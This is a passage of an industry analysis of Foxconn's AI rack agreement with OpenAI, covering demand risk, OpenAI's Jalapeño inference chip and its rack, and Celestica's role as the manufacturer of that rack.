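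Foxconn's shares had risen 4% in 2026 by 12 November, while the main Taiwanese index had risen 49%, Lee and colleagues reported. Shares in Foxconn and other technology companies had plunged the week before on fears about what the Democrats would do after winning the American midterm elections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech giant Foxconn beats forecasts with third-quarter profit jump*. Investors also worried that tighter regulation could slow the construction of data centres.

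The investment bank Morgan Stanley warned that construction delays in the United States could cause a temporary "air pocket" in demand for hardware in 2028, though it was still optimistic about AI infrastructure in the long term, according to Morningstar's *Foxconn Maintains Strong Earnings Growth on Resilient AI, Tech Hardware Demand* (2026). Even customers who can afford racks have little use for them without finished buildings and electricity.

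The bookings Liu described could run out as early as April 2028, the same year the first part of the Ohio campus is due. If waits for transformers or permits delayed sites like this one, Foxconn could have new production lines ready but nowhere to send the racks.

Liu replied in October 2026 that there is no AI bubble, according to 三立新聞網. He distinguished the stock market from the industry, arguing that internet shares had once been in a bubble but the internet itself went on to produce many giant companies. Most businesses and governments are still working out how to use AI, and he expects demand to be far greater once they do.

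The comparison is less reassuring for a hardware maker than Liu suggests. Internet use grew every year after the shares crashed in 2000, but telephone and network companies had already bought more equipment than they needed. Equipment suppliers lost much of their business for several years, and Nortel, a large Canadian supplier, eventually went bankrupt. AI could prove as useful as Liu expects, and cloud companies could still stop buying racks for a year or two.

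His evidence about current demand is stronger. At the November earnings conference he said he saw no sign of a slowdown, and that some customers were speeding up construction so they could start using their computing capacity sooner, 郭 reported. He expected demand to exceed supply in 2027, with chips and memory still scarce. A shortage limits how much customers can overbuy, but it can also lead them to order more than they need, hoping to receive enough. A full order book is therefore weaker evidence of demand than finished racks in use.

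A fall in orders would reverse the economies of scale that helped Foxconn in 2026. If cloud and networking revenue fell by half, total revenue would fall by 27%. Assuming the same gross margin in every division and operating expenses of NT$66 billion a quarter, quarterly operating profit would then fall from NT$115 billion to about NT$66 billion (43%). Foxconn could cut some expenses, but it would still have to pay for most of its new factories.

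Foxconn could also lose money on unsold stock. If it held the $14 billion of stock in the earlier example and had to write off a quarter of it, it would lose $3.5 billion, about as much as its operating profit for the third quarter. Consignment would protect Foxconn from most of this loss but would not fill its empty production lines.

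## Who is building OpenAI's racks

By early December 2026, more than a year after the agreement, there was no public sign that OpenAI had ordered a rack under it or that Foxconn had built a prototype. Contract manufacturers often keep such work private, so either may have happened without being announced. But OpenAI developed the rack for its first chip, Jalapeño, with another manufacturer, the Canadian company Celestica.

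### The Jalapeño chip

On 24 June 2026, OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for inference (running a finished model to answer users) rather than for training new models. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that it designed the chip around its own models and software, that Broadcom prepared the design for manufacturing and supplies the networking chips, and that Celestica contributes its experience with boards, racks and complete systems.

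OpenAI says it took nine months to go from the initial design to tape-out, when the finished chip design is sent to the factory. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months in *OpenAI Jalapeño* because they start with the hiring of the team in mid-2024. OpenAI's nine months start with the first detailed code for the chip, as ServeTheHome explains in *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), its account of OpenAI's talk at Hot Chips, an annual conference for chip designers.

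The chip taped out in November 2025, the same month as the Foxconn agreement. By then OpenAI had settled the chip's size, power and connections, and the design of its rack was probably well under way, so Foxconn came too late to have much influence on this generation.

Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts and can read its 216 GB of high-bandwidth memory at 15.4 TB per second. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has more memory and reads it faster, at 19.2 TB per second, but uses at least 1,800 watts. Jalapeño can therefore read about 22 GB per second for each watt, compared with less than 11 for Rubin. Jalapeño also saves power by moving data shorter distances, because each of its 64 processing sections has its own section of memory beside it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

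### Performance per watt

OpenAI published its first test results for Jalapeño in August. It ran three openly available models and compared the results with those of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The table shows the highest rate each system reached, counting input and output tokens together. The figures per kilowatt come from OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). The last column compares the systems per chip, using those figures multiplied by each chip's power rating.

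| Model | Nvidia system | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kW | Nvidia, tokens per second per kW | Jalapeño's output per kW compared with Nvidia's | Jalapeño's output per chip compared with Nvidia's |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9 times | 1.11 times |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7 times | 0.83 times |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5 times | 0.77 times |

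On the two larger models, a Jalapeño chip does less work than an Nvidia chip but has half the power rating. OpenAI would need about 30% more chips to match the GB300's output on Kimi K2.5, along with the boards and trays to hold them, so whoever builds the racks would get more business.

The comparison uses the chips' power ratings and leaves out processors, switches and cooling. In OpenAI's tests, Jalapeño never drew more than 550 watts for long, so its real advantage could be larger. But the table shows all the systems producing one token at a time. Nvidia's systems can use a small model to guess several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks together. ServeTheHome reported that Jalapeño's lead fell from 1.7 to 1.5 times when the GB300 did this on DeepSeek R1.

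Jalapeño's real competitor is Vera Rubin, which was already shipping in August. Shan and colleagues, who watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, found that Jalapeño also produced more tokens per megawatt than Vera Rubin had in its early published results, at about the same cost per token. They point out that the tests used short, single requests, while AI agents hold long conversations that put more strain on memory and networks. The next version of the chip, already in production, should improve performance per watt by about 25%.

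### The rack around the chip

Jalapeño's rack has two cabinets side by side. One holds eight switch trays and 16 trays with eight Jalapeño accelerators each. The other holds 16 trays of ordinary processors, which feed data to the accelerators. OpenAI named the trays after curry dishes, calling the accelerator trays "Vindaloo" and the processor trays "Katsu".

| | Jalapeño, both cabinets | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 |
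|---|---:|---:|
| Accelerators | 128 | 72 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 27.6 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,970 TB/s | 1,400 TB/s |
| Power | About 160 kW | About 227 kW |

The two cabinets take up more floor space than Nvidia's single rack, but Shan and colleagues say OpenAI is more limited by power than by space or money. The layout also spreads out the heat, although the accelerator cabinet still draws 130 kW, which almost certainly requires liquid cooling.

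Copper cables at the back connect the chips to the switches, much as in Nvidia's rack. The network uses Ethernet and gives each chip 600 GB per second in each direction within the rack. Up to 16 racks can work as one system of 2,048 chips, linked by copper and optical fibre, but each chip has only 200 GB per second for traffic between racks.

Eight more cables connect each accelerator tray to its processor tray, running across the front from one cabinet to the other. That makes 128 cables per rack, which technicians probably have to attach once both cabinets are in place. Nvidia has been removing loose cables from its trays to speed up assembly, so this part of OpenAI's rack looks like something an experienced manufacturer could improve in the next generation.

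With the same 20% allowance for cooling and other overheads, one gigawatt supports about 5,200 of these two-cabinet racks. In autumn 2025, The Next Platform's *Broadcom Goes Wide With AI Systems And Takes On The ODMs* estimated that OpenAI's 10 GW deal with Broadcom would be worth $160 billion to $200 billion. That works out at about $3.1 million to $3.8 million per rack, close to the price of an Nvidia rack. The estimate predates the published design, so it is only a rough guide.

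### When OpenAI will deploy it

OpenAI planned to start deploying Jalapeño by the end of 2026. It expected to have a limited number of systems in place that year and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Shan and colleagues expect production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of the output at the end of that year. They say OpenAI's next goal is 100 megawatts, or about 520 racks, which is 1% of the capacity in the Broadcom deal.

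OpenAI may not buy most of the hardware. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil Jalapeño, a custom chip built for LLM inference* reports that Microsoft is expected to buy 40% of the chips, and OpenAI is also working with smaller cloud companies. A company can therefore build racks to OpenAI's design without an order from OpenAI. It is also unclear who sells the finished racks. Broadcom had begun selling whole racks as well as chips by autumn 2025, so Celestica may be Broadcom's subcontractor.

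### Where Celestica builds

The companies did not name a factory when they announced Jalapeño. Celestica has several candidates, in Texas and abroad.

The best known is a new campus in Fort Worth, Texas, with more than a million square feet of space, which Celestica plans to use for data centre hardware and other products. The project should cost $876 million and create 1,715 jobs by the end of 2029, according to Hillwood's *Canadian electronics manufacturer to build $876 million Fort Worth campus* (2026). The city council approved a ten-year tax break for it in May 2026. Because the campus is so new, it is very unlikely to have built the first Jalapeño racks, though it could build later ones.

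Celestica also has a 286,000-square-foot factory in Richardson, near Dallas. It is spending $25 million to renovate the building by 31 December 2026, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026). That date would suit a product whose production increases in 2027, but the state's record does not identify a customer. Celestica is also adding several buildings in Thailand and investing in its sites in Mexico and Japan, I-Connect007 reported. If the racks come from Thailand, OpenAI's first chip will do little for the American manufacturing that the company promoted in the Foxconn agreement.

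Celestica's results suggest it has won very large orders. Its revenue rose 83% to $5.83 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it expects $40 billion in 2027, up from about $21 billion in 2026, according to Evertiq's *Celestica expects revenue to almost double to $40 billion in 2027* (2026). Its chief executive, Rob Mionis, credited demand from large cloud companies and "frontier AI labs". OpenAI is a frontier AI lab and the timing fits Jalapeño, but Mionis did not name any customers.

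Foxconn's quarterly revenue is almost 16 times Celestica's. OpenAI has not explained why it chose the smaller company, but it may have wanted Celestica's experience with networking equipment, since Jalapeño's rack relies heavily on Ethernet switches. A smaller company might also give OpenAI more attention than Foxconn could while Foxconn's production lines were full of Nvidia racks.

### How Foxconn's hardware could reach OpenAI

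Foxconn's hardware could reach OpenAI in three ways, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

| Type of rack | Likely buyer | Evidence that Foxconn builds it for OpenAI's use |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia racks | Cloud companies such as Oracle | Strong, though nobody has published deliveries by site |
| Racks for OpenAI's own chips | Microsoft and other cloud companies | None, and OpenAI names Celestica as its partner |
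| Racks designed under the 2025 agreement | Unknown | None |

Nvidia racks are almost certainly the main way Foxconn's hardware reaches OpenAI today, because Foxconn supplies so many of them to Oracle. Some of Foxconn's racks are very likely running OpenAI's models. However, Foxconn's six buildings in Houston serve Nvidia's customers in general, and no public record links their racks to a particular OpenAI site.

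This business will probably continue even if Jalapeño fails, because OpenAI still needs other chips to train its models. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, told Axios that OpenAI's computing would include Jalapeño, Nvidia and AMD chips. But Foxconn was supplying Oracle before November 2025, so growth in Nvidia racks is not evidence that the agreement has worked.

For Jalapeño, all the public evidence points to Celestica. Tom's Hardware reported that Celestica would make the hardware around the chip, and OpenAI's engineers thanked Broadcom and Celestica at the end of their Hot Chips talk. Foxconn could still supply connectors, cables or cooling parts unannounced, as many companies do for any large rack, but such ordinary component orders would not need a design agreement.

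Racks produced under the agreement would be the clearest sign of its success, but also the hardest to recognise. If Foxconn changed the cooling in an Nvidia rack after talking to OpenAI, the result would still look like an Nvidia rack. Oracle might buy thousands of them, and neither Oracle nor Foxconn would have to mention the agreement. Claims about the agreement's benefits are therefore difficult to test, because some of those benefits could go unseen.

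### What Liu was referring to in October

On 30 October 2026, Liu mentioned another collaboration with OpenAI and said the companies would announce it once they had confirmed the details. AsiaOne added that any deal would build on the 2025 agreement, but this seems to be the reporters' interpretation, since Liu did not elaborate.

No official announcement appears to have followed by early December. The only related news was a 19 November report in the Securities Times, a Chinese newspaper, that FIH Mobile, a Foxconn subsidiary, had won an order to assemble OpenAI's first smartphone. The newspaper cited supply chain sources, and the size of the order and the production schedule were not yet known, according to 每经网's *OpenAI进军手机领域 富士康旗下富智康集团获组装订单* (2026). The phone could go on sale in late 2027 or 2028, and several other Apple suppliers are involved, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's first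 smartphone could launch in 2027 with help from iPhone manufacturer* (2026).

Liu may have been talking about the phone. The report came less than three weeks after his statement, and Foxconn is best known for assembling phones. He could equally have meant racks, power equipment or robots, since OpenAI is looking for American manufacturers of several kinds of hardware.

If the report about the phone is right, Foxconn's first known order from OpenAI will be for a consumer product, not data centre hardware. The companies' relationship would then be stronger than the rack agreement alone suggests, but the order would not help readers judge the joint rack design.

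### New leadership for OpenAI's data centres

On 14 October, two weeks before Liu spoke, Uday Ruddarraju took charge of both computing and infrastructure at OpenAI, replacing Sachin Katti, who will stay as an adviser (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*). Ruddarraju previously ran infrastructure at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, where he worked on a training run that used 100,000 GPUs. He joined OpenAI in July 2025 and became its chief technology officer for computing a year later.

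Katti had joined from Intel only in late 2025. OpenAI's head of data centres, Chris Malone, had also left by August 2026, and Peter Hoeschele, a central figure in Stargate, had gone to Meta with two colleagues. Much of the team that might have worked with Foxconn in the agreement's first year has therefore left OpenAI.

This change matters more for the Foxconn agreement than it would for a normal supply contract, because a new manager has to honour a signed order but can let joint design work lapse without breaking any promise. However, the business leaders who reported to Katti are keeping their jobs, and Altman met Liu after the change, which suggests that the relationship doesn't depend on who runs OpenAI's data centres.

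Ruddarraju also takes over sites where OpenAI has more control over the equipment. Katti oversaw a $30 billion project in Georgia, the first data centre that OpenAI designed and led itself. At a site like this, OpenAI can choose the power and cooling systems directly, which could give Foxconn a chance to supply them even if another company supplies the racks.

### Has Celestica overtaken Foxconn?

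Jalapeño, OpenAI's own chip, is the best evidence that later events have made the agreement outdated. A rack for this chip was the obvious project for a joint design with Foxconn, because OpenAI has more freedom in designing one than it has with Nvidia's hardware. Celestica's role may also last, since OpenAI calls the chip the first step in a "multi-generation compute platform" and mentions Celestica's expertise in describing that platform. There is also little room for a new design at OpenAI's largest planned site, in Ohio, because nearly all the racks there will use Nvidia's systems.

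The dates make this less damaging for Foxconn than it looks. OpenAI finished designing Jalapeño in the month it signed the agreement, so it probably chose Celestica before Foxconn had a chance to compete. If a new rack takes 24 months to develop, as in the earlier example, one started in November 2025 would not be ready until November 2027. The lack of news after one year is therefore consistent with both a project on schedule and an abandoned one.

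OpenAI may eventually need a second manufacturer. The Broadcom deal covers 10 GW by the end of 2029, or about 52,000 Jalapeño racks. Spread evenly over the three years from 2027, they come to about 330 racks a week, or 660 cabinets. Foxconn could already build 1,000 AI racks a week in late 2025, while Celestica is still constructing its largest American site. At The Next Platform's price, the racks would be worth $53 billion to $67 billion a year, well above the revenue Celestica expects from all its customers in 2027. Much of that value is in the chips, which Celestica may never have to buy, so the number of racks is a better guide to the strain on its factories.

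OpenAI's next two chips will test whether the Foxconn agreement is still producing racks for OpenAI's own chips. In August, OpenAI reported that the second generation was "deep in development" and that the third was "taking shape". If Foxconn has a part in the second generation, its engineers should already be working on the rack. If OpenAI again names only Celestica, it will be hard to argue that the agreement is still producing such racks. The third generation is early enough in development for Foxconn to influence the chip's size, power and connections as well as the rack around it.

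For now, the design-phase explanation is slightly more convincing, mainly because the companies have had so little time. Foxconn's power and cooling work also depends less on who builds the racks, because a cabinet that Celestica builds still needs coolant distribution units, pipes and power equipment, which Foxconn could supply from its American factories.
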